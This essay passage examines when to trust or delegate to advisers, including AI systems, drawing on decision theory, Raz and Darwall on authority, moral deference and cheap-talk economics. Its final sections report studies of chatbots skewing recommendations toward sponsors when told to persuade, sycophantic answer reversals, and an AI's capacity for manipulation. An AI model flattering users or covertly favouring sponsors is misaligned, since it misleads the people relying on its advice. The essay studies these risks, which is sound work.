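Following the adviser can also be worse than having no adviser. Suppose the first bet now loses 2 in world B, and the alternative is not betting rather than the second bet. An adviser with no commission recommends betting only in A, which is worth 0.5 to you on average. An adviser with a commission above 1.4 recommends betting in both worlds, and you lose 0.5 on average. Without an adviser, you would decline and get 0. If you don't know whether there is a commission, you should follow a recommendation to bet only if you think the chance of one is below 50%.

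*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to AI agents with their own utilities. Under some technical assumptions, you should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if learning its beliefs and utilities would lead you to share its preferences between any two acts. This nearly requires perfect agreement. A commission of 0.1 doesn't change the adviser's choice between the original pair of bets, but it could change a choice between two options that the adviser thinks are almost equally good. Someone who delegates every decision will eventually face a choice like that.

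Herrmann and colleagues think that, for a particular kind of decision, delegating to an agent with different aims can still make sense if it knows enough more than you. One of their examples shows how easily the difference in aims can cancel the benefit of that knowledge. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances. You can open it and get what it contains, or leave it and get 0. Opening it is worth 2 on average. An agent first learns one of the values that isn't in the box. If the agent wanted what you want, letting it decide would be worth about 2.33. But the agent values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than you do, with equal chances. Letting it decide is then worth about 1.92 to you, averaged over the twelve possible cases, so you would do better to ignore the agent and open the box.

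A commission does no harm if you can get the adviser's honest probabilities and choose the bet yourself. Models of strategic advice cover whether an adviser with a commission would report those probabilities honestly.

### Trusting a forecaster about rain

Value and Total Trust require you to trust an adviser about everything, which few people would do. In the online essay *Local Trust*, Levinstein restricts Total Trust to particular questions. You might trust a weather forecaster about rain but ignore her views on share prices.

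His forecaster, Alice, always gives one of four probabilities of rain:

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing Alice's forecast, you think there is a 40% chance of rain. If you learn only that her forecast is at least 75%, your probability rises to 75%, as Total Trust requires. But if you learn that it is exactly 75%, your probability should be 70%, which violates Reflection. So when the question is limited to rain, you can totally trust Alice without adopting her exact figures, even if she isn't modest and is quite certain of her own opinions.

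Levinstein says that for any bet about rain, you would do at least as well letting Alice decide as deciding before you hear her forecast, but you would do better still by combining her forecast with what you know. Suppose a bet wins 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't. It is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%.

| How you use Alice | When you bet | Average result |
|---|---|---|
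| Ignore her | Never | 0 |
| Let her decide | When she says 75% or 100% | 0.3 × 28 − 0.1 × 72 = 1.20 |
| Hear her forecast, then decide | Only when she says 100% | 1/15 × 28 = about 1.87 |

The extra 0.67 comes from knowing that Alice is slightly overconfident when she says 75%. You can use that knowledge only if she gives you a number. If she says "take the bet", you can't tell whether her forecast was 75% or 100%. Your probability of rain is then 75%, which is above 72%, so you should take the bet, and you end up with 1.20. A recommendation can therefore be worth less than the probability behind it, even when the adviser wants exactly what you want.

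One reader of the essay asked whether the example was meant to make you a better judge than Alice of how reliable her forecasts are. The reply was broadly yes, because Alice is an expert on rain but not necessarily on the quality of her own opinions. An adviser can know a subject very well and still be wrong about how often its 75% forecasts come true.

The theory of local trust is also less complete than the global version. The argument for two options covers any decision about whether to take a bet on rain. For decisions with more than two options, Dorst and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that trusting an adviser about a question justifies letting it make every decision that depends on that question, but they had proved only the converse.

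If you reason correctly and listening has no downside, hearing an adviser out and then deciding yourself is on average at least as good as delegating the choice, because you could always do what the adviser would have done. So trusting an adviser's beliefs isn't enough to justify delegating to it. You also need a reason not to make the final choice yourself. For instance, you might not have time, or you might tend to overrule the adviser when you shouldn't.

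### What else delegation requires

A decision may depend on questions outside the adviser's competence. When Dorst and colleagues define Value for a single question, they include only decisions whose payoffs depend entirely on its answer. A bet on rain qualifies, but most decisions that involve rain don't, because their payoffs also depend on other things.

Suppose you are organising a concert and Alice says there is a 25% chance of rain, which you accept. An outdoor concert is worth 10 if it stays dry, and an indoor one is worth 4 either way. Alice assumes that your insurance will limit the loss from rain to 5, so she values the outdoor concert at 6.25 (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 5) and recommends it. If the policy doesn't cover rain and you would lose 20, the outdoor concert is worth only 2.5 and the indoor concert is the better choice. Alice was right about the weather, but letting her decide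 meant relying on her assumption about insurance too. You could instead ask her about the rain, ask a broker about the policy, and combine the answers yourself.

The adviser also needs the right list of options. The theorem compares choices from a single list, so it doesn't cover good options missing from that list, such as the drug treatment the singer's surgeon never mentioned. According to *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), an expert's number depends on the expert's choice of frame, and non-specialists should ask what the frame leaves out, because they know what is at stake for them. Finding what is left out is harder with AI output, because the frame is implicit in the training data and the system's design, where neither the system nor the user can easily identify it.

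Sometimes the adviser has more options than you do, which Herrmann and colleagues call "reach". In one of their examples, two people have the same beliefs and aims, but one can access three boxes and the other can access those and two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, the first person makes about 0.67 per box and the second makes 1.9. Delegating to the second person is therefore worthwhile, even though they know nothing extra. But reach can also make things worse. Herrmann and colleagues point out that an AI system may have options that humans lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may get into situations that a human never would. This is mainly a risk of delegation, since someone who receives a recommendation can still refuse it.

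Herrmann and colleagues also assume in their theorems that the adviser always picks the option with the highest expected utility. They accept that this is often false of AI systems, whose preferences may be inconsistent or change with the context. A chatbot might give an accurate probability and then recommend something that doesn't follow from it. In that case, it could be right to trust the probability but not the recommendation.

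Finally, you may know something that the adviser doesn't. Suppose Alice says 75%, which you treat as 70%, and you then see a new satellite image that is four times as likely before a dry day as before a rainy one. The odds of rain fall from 7:3 to 7:12, a probability of about 37%. Alice hasn't seen the image and would still accept an even bet on rain, which you should now refuse. If there is time, you can tell her about it and ask again. But if you have already let her bet for you, the image is useful only if you can still reach her or cancel the bet.

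## Does knowing better give an adviser authority over what you do?

A singer who refuses an operation her surgeon recommends may be making a mistake, but few people would say she has disobeyed the surgeon. If her employer tells her to perform at eight and she stays home, she has disobeyed, even if staying home was sensible. The employer has practical authority over her, and the surgeon does not. Joseph Raz, whose theory of political authority Zagzebski adapted for beliefs, thought that practical authority depends on how well the directives serve the people who receive them. If he is right, an AI adviser that is more reliable than its users might be entitled to direct them.

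### Raz's service conception

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting your will to someone else's. His answer is called the service conception, because an authority has to serve reasons that its subjects already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds three clear conditions in it:

- The normal justification thesis: you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by trying to follow the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
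- The dependence thesis: the authority bases its directives on those same reasons.
- The independence condition: on this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for yourself.

*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) uses the stock example of a law about which side of the road to drive on. The law seems to meet all three conditions. Drivers already have reason to avoid collisions, and they will avoid more of them by following the law than by guessing what each oncoming driver will do. The legislator chose a side for the same reason, to avoid collisions. And hardly anyone's life would go better if they chose a side themselves.

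A directive that meets the conditions gives you what Raz calls a protected reason. This combines a reason to do as directed with a preemptive or "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on certain considerations that point the other way, such as the time a late driver would save in the wrong lane. The dependence thesis helps to explain why the driver should set that time saving aside. The legislator has already taken people's wish to arrive quickly into account, so a driver who weighed it again would be counting it twice.

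The independence condition limits which decisions an authority can make for you. Raz thinks people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by taking on projects and relationships, so it can be better to make a choice yourself even if someone else would choose more wisely. A man's parents might pick a better husband for him than he would, but still have no authority over whom he marries.

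According to Kirby, consent can justify an authority under this theory only if the authority already comes close to meeting the conditions. So ticking a box to accept an AI system's recommendations wouldn't by itself make the system an authority.

Critics have long worried that any authority of this kind takes away people's autonomy. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets Raz against the anarchist Robert Wolff, who held that authority and moral autonomy are incompatible. Raz answers that you remain self-reliant because you use your own judgement to recognise who has authority. He compares this to taking advice or using technical devices.

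That answer works only if people can tell who has authority, and Raz later wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable". Kirby takes this to mean that you must believe the authority meets the conditions, and that a reasonable inquiry would confirm it, though you needn't have made the inquiry. He also finds a conflict in Raz's work. The belief requirement protects self-reliance, but Raz's account of government seems to require that governments have authority over citizens who hold false beliefs about what is good.

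### Could an AI adviser meet these conditions?

Raz's normal justification thesis applies to particular matters, not to advisers as a whole. A medical AI that is more reliable than the singer about which treatments work could satisfy it on the dose of a drug but not on whether she should give up singing.

The dependence thesis is harder to apply. Kirby describes it as requiring the authority itself to try to weigh the subject's reasons, and it is controversial whether an AI system tries to do anything. But even if we ask only whether the singer's reasons affect the output, some accurate systems would fail. A system that recommends whatever most patients chose could often give her a good answer that doesn't depend on her career at all. A system that asks about her career and changes its recommendation accordingly comes closer to meeting the requirement.

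Raz also requires that the subject be able to know that the directives are the ones a fully informed person would give. An AI that is always right but that nobody can check would therefore have no authority over anyone. Placani (2021) sees good reasons to doubt that people can satisfy this condition. An AI may be easier to assess than a legislator in one respect, because a hospital can test it on thousands of past cases. But the results apply only to the version tested and to similar patients. They also measure only how well it predicts outcomes, which is just part of knowing what the singer has most reason to do.

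The conflict Kirby found matters here too. If authority requires belief, a well-tested AI has no authority over a patient who wrongly distrusts it. If authority doesn't require belief, someone could claim that the AI's directives bind her even though she rejects them. The belief requirement seems right for advisers, because without it they could gain authority over people just by becoming more accurate.

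Better predictions may not help satisfy the independence condition. An AI might predict with 99% accuracy which of two careers the singer would enjoy more, and it could still be better for her to choose. But the condition compares the benefit of a better decision with the value of choosing for oneself, so a large enough improvement could outweigh that value in some cases. Most people would give up choosing their own anaesthetic dose for even a small gain in safety.

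Raz's theory fits AI best when the directive itself changes what people have reason to do. Suppose a hospital's software assigns surgeons to operating theatres. A surgeon has reason to use theatre 2 at three o'clock because the software has assigned everyone else elsewhere, and this is true even if she understands the scheduling problem as well as the software's designers do. But the hospital chose to have the software assign theatres, and she would answer to the hospital for ignoring the schedule. It therefore seems more natural to say that the hospital has the authority and exercises it through the software.

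The same goes for public bodies. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's theory to governments that use AI, and begins by distinguishing authorities that give reasons to believe from those that give reasons to act. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must also be able to determine whether those with power over them exercise it legitimately and with proper authority. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) puts the assessment of legitimacy before any discussion of benefits. On these views, predicting reoffending better than judges do doesn't give a system the right to decide who gets bail.

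### Darwall's objection

The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks that someone never gains authority over you just because you would do better by following their directives. He imagines that he has good reason to save for retirement, that he would save more successfully by following a financial expert's directives, and that he has no sufficient reason to refuse. Under the normal justification thesis, the expert then seems to have authority over him. But she has no right to his obedience. If he spends the money on a boat, he has been imprudent, but he hasn't wronged her.

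In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) says that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Similarly, if someone offers you a million pounds to treat them as your boss, you have an excellent reason to do it, but the offer doesn't make them your boss. For Darwall, authority is "second-personal", meaning that it is a standing to make demands of another person and hold them to account.

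Raz (2010) replied to Darwall in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, and McBride reconstructs the argument. Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority, but denies that his theory gives her any. He holds that she has epistemic authority, so when she names a pension fund, Darwall should believe that it is the best one. She then no longer knows better than he does which fund he should choose, and the normal justification thesis no longer applies. Star and Delmas (2011) side with Raz on what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism, but prefer a different account of authority from either.

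Raz's reply works if the client lacks only information. It is less convincing if he knows that he should save but keeps spending anyway. Hearing the name of a fund won't stop him, and he might do much better if he treated the expert's monthly instructions as binding. She would still have no right to his obedience. Raz could answer that meeting the normal justification thesis isn't always sufficient for authority, as he repeated in 2010. But then something else has to explain where her standing would come from, which was Darwall's point.

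McBride also points out that if the thesis stops applying once the client knows which fund is best, it is hard to use it to show that the expert is an epistemic authority either. But Raz's reply works only if she is one.

For an AI adviser, the agreement between Raz and Darwall may matter more than their dispute. Neither thinks that an expert gains practical authority over a client just by knowing which fund is best, so an investment app doesn't gain authority over its user just by picking funds better than he does. A user who ignores the app may be foolish, but he isn't disobeying an authority. He could give a human adviser some standing by promising her that he will save £200 a month and asking her to hold him to it. He can set an app to remind him to save, but ignoring the reminders wouldn't break a promise to the app.

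### Can an AI adviser be answerable?

McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, agrees with Zagzebski that authority over belief parallels authority over action, but he thinks this holds only when one person tells another something. If you copy your neighbour's gardening because she is better at it, you aren't obeying her, since she hasn't told you to do anything. For the same reason, McMyler doesn't think you submit to her authority by adopting her beliefs about roses. Raz treats authority as a power that people exercise through acts such as giving orders, which they normally perform to change what others have reason to do. Nobody holds a belief for that purpose, but if your neighbour tells you to prune in March, she has performed an act of this kind.

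McMyler also doubts that beliefs can have preemptive reasons in Raz's sense. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act for some other reason, and Raz thinks you can choose whether to act for a given reason. But evidence bears on whether a claim is true, and "whether to believe this because of my swollen ankles" isn't a claim, so there can't be evidence for or against it. If McMyler is right, preemption makes sense for following orders but not for believing experts. Zagzebski could reply that she means something looser than Raz does, and McMyler accepts that she may.

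McMyler's last argument is the most relevant to AI. A car's GPS can give you a reason to take the next exit, and it may be sensible to let that reason replace your own sense of direction, but you still aren't obeying the GPS. So if instruments can give preemptive reasons, preemption can't be all there is to authority. McMyler suggests that the missing element is responsibility. Someone who tells you that a claim is true takes on some responsibility for your believing it, and someone who orders you to act takes on some responsibility for what you do. Only agents can be responsible, so you can't hand any of your responsibility to a GPS.

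An AI adviser is harder to classify than a GPS, because a chatbot can respond to a challenge with reasons. If giving reasons were enough to make an adviser answerable, a chatbot might qualify, although its reasons may not be what led to the advice. But people also answer for advice by apologising, paying compensation or losing a licence. A chatbot can print an apology, but it has no money or licence to lose. McMyler mentions that instruments might have authority derived from their designers. A company could take responsibility for its system's advice by agreeing to pay for the harm it causes, or refuse responsibility by disclaiming all liability.

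It can be reasonable to rely on an AI that can't be held accountable for its advice, just as it is reasonable to rely on a thermometer. But someone who relies on an AI keeps responsibility that a human adviser would have shared. If a doctor follows a senior colleague's instruction and the patient dies, the colleague has to account for the instruction. If she follows an AI instead, its excellent record may excuse her, but nobody else has to answer the family's questions about the advice unless the developer or the hospital has accepted that role.

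### Taking moral conclusions on trust

Advisers can also answer moral questions. In 2014, the philosopher Robert Howell imagined an app called Google Morals. A user who can't decide whether the taste of a steak justifies the animal's suffering types in the question and gets the answer. *Against Moral Deference* (Covaci, 2019) starts from the same case and Howell's sense that "there seems to be something wrong" with using the app.

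The best-known explanation, as Knutzen describes it, comes from Alison Hills. Someone who takes a moral claim on trust may know that it is true without understanding why. If she refuses the steak only because the app told her to, she does the right thing, but she isn't responding to the animal's suffering, so her action has less moral worth. Howell and Hills both connect this to virtue, which involves appreciating the reasons for a moral judgement as well as reaching the right judgement. Sarah McGrath also appeals to moral worth and presents moral expertise as a puzzle for moral realists. If there are moral facts, it is unclear why people shouldn't learn them from experts, as they learn facts about physics.

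Defenders of moral deference point out that asking someone wiser can prevent bad decisions. Paulina Sliwa argues that we misjudge the cases where deference seems worst. If a grown man has to ask whether it is wrong to torture people for fun, the disturbing thing is his ignorance, and asking is probably the best thing he can do.

David Enoch defends deference by appealing to the people who would suffer from a mistake. He is Israeli, and he imagines discovering that whenever fighting breaks out, he gets swept up in nationalist feeling for weeks before he regrets his first reaction. His colleague Alon reaches the sober view at once. Enoch thinks that if a new conflict begins and he has to vote, he should adopt Alon's opinion. If he insisted on his own, he would put other people at greater risk of being wronged for the sake of his independence.

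Knutzen thinks that Hills and Enoch both overreach. Moral understanding is often hard to achieve, so if missing out on it were the only drawback of deferring, people would lose very little by deferring on difficult questions. Hills's view would also give less educated people less reason to think for themselves, which seems wrong. And someone can defer because she cares about not harming anyone, which looks like a virtuous motive. Knutzen objects that Enoch's argument would require people to defer whenever someone else is even slightly more reliable. Parents don't have to hand over their children to people who would raise them slightly better, and Knutzen thinks that a similar amount of risk is permissible in moral decisions.

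He proposes a presumption against moral deference, though serious risks can override it. The presumption applies more strongly to keeping a belief on trust than to forming one. A student who accepts her professor's moral conclusion in class can work through the argument later, but it would be disappointing if she could still only cite the professor twenty years later.

Knutzen gives four reasons for the presumption. People should be able to justify their conduct to each other, and "Sam told me" is a poor justification. People who live under moral norms, and blame each other for breaking them, should know what the norms are for. Relying on other people's verdicts leaves a person worse at reasoning about new cases. Finally, societies need independent thinkers to correct mistaken norms.

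An AI could help you justify a decision by giving arguments along with its verdict. If you accept the verdict because the arguments convince you, you are no longer deferring. But if you accept it because of the AI's record and then repeat the arguments to someone you have harmed, you are giving them reasons you didn't act on.

Covaci's argument raises a more practical concern about AI. She thinks a single act of deference does little harm, but repeated deference replaces practical deliberation, so people neither exercise nor develop their ability to deliberate. An app makes repeated deference easier because it is always available, whereas Alon might get tired of answering Enoch's questions.

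The argument about correcting norms is especially strong when many people consult the same system. Suppose that 101 people vote on a moral question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If everyone instead adopts the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes much more reliable, but the group becomes less reliable because the majority is now right only 90% of the time. However, people with the same upbringing tend to make the same moral mistakes, so a real majority could do much worse than 98%, and an AI that didn't share those mistakes might help correct them.

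### When other people bear the risk

Enoch's argument is about the risk of wronging people, and a lower error rate doesn't always mean a lower risk of wronging someone. So the argument doesn't always require people to defer to a more reliable AI when others could suffer. Suppose a manager has to decide whether to dismiss employees accused of theft.

| Per 100 cases | Innocent people dismissed | Thieves kept on | Right decisions |
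|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| AI | 8 | 2 | 90 |

The AI makes half as many mistakes as the manager. But if dismissing an innocent person is five times as bad as keeping a thief, the manager's errors add up to 40 (5 × 5 + 15) and the AI's to 42 (8 × 5 + 2). The manager should defer only if dismissing an innocent person is less than about 4.3 times as bad as keeping a thief. How much worse it is is a moral question, so she needs a moral view, her own or someone else's, before she can use the AI's record to decide whether to defer.

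A user would also need evidence that the AI is good at moral questions. Enoch has some evidence about Alon, because when Enoch is calmer, he keeps agreeing with what Alon said at the start. A user could test an AI the same way by writing down her first reaction and the AI's answer, then returning to the question a month later. But if she has discussed it with the AI in the meantime, any agreement may show only that the AI persuaded her.

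If an AI passed tests of this kind, refusing to defer to it would sometimes be hard to justify. Knutzen accepts that deference is required when someone has to act, the stakes are high and they reasonably believe that another person is better placed to judge. His example is deciding whether to withdraw life support from a patient in a coma. It is hard to see why it should matter that the better judge is a machine, if the belief in its judgement is equally reasonable. Someone who overruled it in order to think for herself would be exposing the patient to a greater risk of a wrong decision for the sake of her own independence.

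Any duty the doctor has to defer to the AI in such a case is owed to the patient. The AI has no claim to obedience, and if the doctor ignores its recommendation, the patient or the family could complain but the AI couldn't. Enoch's argument therefore implies that a person can have a duty to follow an adviser that has no practical authority over them.

### Is your own good different?

Knutzen suggests that the worry about moral deference extends to some personal choices, such as whether to marry someone, whether to have chemotherapy and what to do with a free afternoon. He leaves open which ideals would justify extending it. Covaci extends her argument to prudential deference, since people can also lose practice at deliberating about their own lives.

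Only some of Knutzen's reasons apply easily to the singer. She doesn't owe other people a justification for how much she values her voice, and she isn't blaming anyone for breaking a norm. The worry about losing the ability to reason does apply. So does a version of the point about independent thinkers, because if everyone took the same AI's advice on how to live, people would have fewer kinds of lives to learn from.

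The case for deferring is weaker too. Enoch's argument depends on the risk to others, and if the singer chooses badly, she may be the only one who suffers. She may also take risks with her own happiness that she may not take with someone else's, which is one reason doctors need a patient's informed consent even when they know best. Raz's independence condition is strongest for choices like hers, since by making them she partly decides what will be valuable in her life.

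Fletcher's objection to taking someone's bare word about your own good doesn't settle whether the singer may act on an AI's recommendation. If she were exhausted and had to choose by tomorrow, she could reasonably follow the AI without being convinced that it is right about what her life should contain, and keep thinking about that afterwards if she could still change course. She couldn't change course after an operation that permanently damaged her voice.

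The singer's choice about her own life can also affect other people. If she has two children who live on what she earns, they bear part of the risk of a bad decision. Enoch's argument then begins to apply to her, and "it's my life" becomes a weaker reason for ignoring an adviser she has good grounds to think knows better.

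## How far should you follow an adviser whose aims may differ from yours?

An adviser who knows better than you may still want a different outcome. In the earlier commission example, a payment of just over 1.2 made an accurate adviser's recommendations worthless. Asking such an adviser only for the facts and then deciding yourself may not solve the problem, because an adviser who cares what you do with the facts has a reason to distort them. Economists have found cases where you would do better to let the adviser choose.

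### Why an interested expert stays vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of advice from an expert with an interest in the outcome. In such "cheap talk" models, the expert can make any claim without penalty, and the listener can't check it.

Suppose the singer strains her voice and asks a therapist how much treatment she needs. The right amount, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 (none) to 1 (a year of weekly sessions). The therapist knows x. Her loss is the square of the gap between the amount she has and x, so being twice as far off is four times as bad. The therapist charges by the session and would like her to have x + b, where b is the divergence of aims. If b is 0.1, he would like her to have about five weeks more than she needs.

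If the decision-maker believes whatever number her adviser gives, he will say 0.5 when she needs 0.4. If she learns to subtract 0.1, he will say 0.6, and she will end up at 0.5 again. He can offset any correction she makes, so she can't rely on an exact figure from him.

She can rely on vague advice. Suppose he says only "a short course" or "a long course", and she takes these to mean 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. She then picks the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If she needs 0.2, he would like her to have 0.3. Saying "long" would give her 0.35 more than that, and saying "short" only 0.15 less, so he truthfully says "short". If she needs exactly 0.3, he would like her to have 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so above 0.3 he says "long".

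Crawford and Sobel prove that the expert in their model always advises this way, revealing only which interval contains the truth. In the therapist's case, each interval is 4b wider than the one below it, so his advice is vaguest about long courses, which he has a motive to recommend. He can use at most three intervals when b is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25 there is only one, so he can't tell her anything she would have reason to believe.

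### Why letting the adviser choose can be better

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works out what each approach costs the person advised. If the singer decides without any information, she should choose 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she delegates, the therapist gives her exactly b too much every time, so she loses b². If she listens and then decides, and his advice has n intervals, her average loss is:

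1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3

| Divergence of aims (b) | Listening, then deciding | Delegating | Deciding uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.1, her loss from listening is three times her loss from delegating. If she delegates, she stops five weeks too late. If she only listens, her typical error is about nine weeks, and someone who needs the full year would stop 18 weeks early. At b = 0.3, she can learn nothing from his advice, so she should decide alone.

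The earlier point that hearing an adviser out is at least as good as delegating assumed that listening has no downside. Here it has one, because the therapist says less when he expects her to correct him. If she delegates, he has nobody to persuade and uses everything he knows. Delegating also prevents her from correcting him later. If she only promised to follow his advice without correcting it, she would be tempted to break the promise once he said 0.5, because she would then know that 0.4 was right.

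Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that delegating beats communicating as long as the conflict is not too large relative to your uncertainty. Suppose the singer already knows that she needs between 0.4 and 0.6. Her expected loss from deciding alone is then only 0.003 (0.2²/12), while her loss from delegating to the therapist with b = 0.1 is still 0.010. She should therefore decide for herself in this case, although she should delegate to him if she knows nothing about what she needs.

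Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes things worse unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because an adviser who could face a veto has to propose something you will accept, so the proposal depends less on what the adviser knows.

A limit on the adviser's choices works better. In the therapist's case, it is best to let him pick any amount up to 1 − b, which reduces the singer's loss from delegating to b² − 4b³/3. At b = 0.3, a limit of 0.7 cuts her loss from 0.090 to 0.054, which makes delegating better than deciding alone. With the best limit for each b, delegating stays better until b reaches 0.5. But she has to know roughly how far his aims differ from hers, and in which direction, to set the limit.

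The advantage of delegating can disappear when there are only two options. If the singer has to choose between an operation and waiting, her surgeon can only recommend one or the other. Following that recommendation gives her the same result as delegating, and she can still ignore it if she suspects the surgeon earns a large commission. The case for delegating to a slightly biased adviser is therefore strongest for questions of degree, such as a dose or a sum to invest.

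### When you don't know how far the aims diverge

So far the singer has known b. If she doesn't, Ottaviani shows that delegating costs her the average of b². Suppose b is usually 0.05, but is 0.8 with probability p:

cost of delegating = (1 − p) × 0.0025 + p × 0.64

Her expected loss from delegating exceeds 1/12 once p passes about 13%, and she would then do better to decide uninformed. The average divergence at that point is only about 0.145. If she knew for certain that b was 0.145, her loss from delegating would be 0.021, so the choice to delegate would be easy. But squaring gives large divergences much more weight, and the 0.8 case accounts for 97% of her expected loss. An adviser's average divergence is therefore a poor guide to whether you should delegate.

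A limit helps here too. If she stops the therapist from choosing more than 0.95, he can do much less damage in the bad case and the usual case gets slightly better, so p would have to pass about 31% before she should decide alone.

She might not know which way the adviser leans either. Ottaviani considers an adviser who is equally likely to want b too much or b too little. If this adviser says 0.5, the right amount is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, so 0.5 is also her own best guess. She has no reason to correct the figure, and the adviser has no reason to exaggerate. At b = 0.1, her loss from listening is now 0.0087, compared with 0.010 from delegating. Someone who has no idea which way an adviser leans therefore has less reason to give up the final say than someone who knows that it leans towards spending.

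### What the model leaves out

Losses in the therapist's case are bounded. Even with b = 0.8, the loss from delegating is less than eight times the loss from deciding alone. If a bad adviser could cause a loss of 100, the singer should stop delegating once p exceeds 0.08%, or about one in 1,200. The 13% threshold could be far too lenient for high-stakes decisions.

The therapist also knows how reliable he is. Suppose an adviser has the right figure half the time and a meaningless one otherwise, and can't tell which. An adviser who allows for this will move every figure towards 0.5, and delegating at b = 0.1 then gives an expected loss of 0.073, still better than deciding alone. If the adviser treats every figure as correct, the expected loss is 0.093. Even at b = 0, delegating to this overconfident adviser would be no better than deciding alone.

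In the basic model, the expert already has the information. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn, and find that communication beats delegation in some problems. An expert who makes the decision himself will learn what is best for him. If he has to persuade you instead, you will discount advice based on that research, so in some cases he has a reason to learn things that are equally useful to both of you.

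Some claims can also be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which experts can withhold information but not lie. A singer who can see the scan is in a better position than one who has only the therapist's word, because she can be suspicious of anything missing.

Finally, the singer fully accounts for the therapist's motives, but many clients wouldn't. Ottaviani also considers naive clients, who do exactly what the adviser says. If half the clients are naive and the therapist can't tell which, the therapist adds 0.2 to every figure instead of 0.1. The sceptical clients subtract 0.2 and learn the exact truth, while the naive ones act on a figure that is 0.2 too high and lose 0.04, four times what they would have lost if everyone had been naive. If only one client in five is naive, the therapist adds 0.5.

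Teaching people to be sceptical can therefore hurt those who don't learn, although Ottaviani suspects this effect would be weaker if amounts were capped at 1. Naive clients also give companies a reason to pay advisers for favourable advice, because commissions can't raise sales if every client sees through them. A chatbot advises millions of people, and some of them will take its advice literally.

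### What could an AI adviser's interests be?

These results matter even if an AI adviser doesn't want anything. If its choices lean by b, delegating to it causes an average loss of b², whatever the cause of the lean. The lean could come from the provider's commercial aims, a trained tendency to please, or aims that nobody intended. The adviser could also exaggerate strategically without anyone intending it. If a provider trained a system to sell more therapy and users began to discount its advice, training would favour stronger claims because those would still sell.

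#### Commercial aims

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, a page OpenAI published in February 2026. An advert next to an answer needn't affect the answer, so the more important question is what happens when the sponsor's interests influence the advice itself.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), AI models recommended books, some of them sponsored. Without an instruction to persuade, the models described sponsored and other books in almost the same way. When told to persuade, they used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, and added caveats or warnings 55 points more often to the others. Outright false claims were rare, at 3 points. The instruction seems to have caused the bias, which should worry users because they rarely see a chatbot's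 instructions. Since the models mostly changed their emphasis, a user who checked every factual claim could find few errors and still get bad advice.

Persuasion of this kind also affects what people choose. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 people chose eBooks. The sponsored books were selected at random, so sponsorship was no sign of quality. Many more people chose them when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they appeared in ordinary search placement. But the experimenters found no significant decline in how participants valued keeping the book against $1, so the experiments didn't show that the chatbot left people worse off. The stakes were also much lower than in a decision about whether to have an operation.

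Users may be able to protect themselves with a short prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and a prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect of sponsorship in every model. This is better than the cheap-talk model would lead us to expect, probably because these chatbots weren't adapting to users who discount their advice. But a provider could train a system to favour sponsors in tables too. The paper also treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that better-informed users can't fix.

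A chatbot could also influence users through its questions. *Selective Elicitation* studies this for shopping agents, though only with simulated users. If a clinic's chatbot asked the singer how much her hoarse voice bothers her, but never asked about her budget, it could recommend a year of therapy that fits all her answers but that she can't afford.

#### A tendency to please

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy to be a general property of models trained on human feedback and traced it partly to people's preference for agreeable answers. It also cites a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues, in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when a user asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

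In a more recent experiment, Alnasser and colleagues put 2,310 scripted challenges to 14 models and found a more mixed picture. The models affirmed the user in some way in 85% of their replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. Even when they apologised, they usually stood by what they had said. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of cases, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

Abandoning a claim isn't always a mistake, and the study doesn't treat it as one. But the scripted challenges mostly expressed disagreement without offering new evidence. The models also seem to differ too much for general statements about how far "AI" gives in to users.

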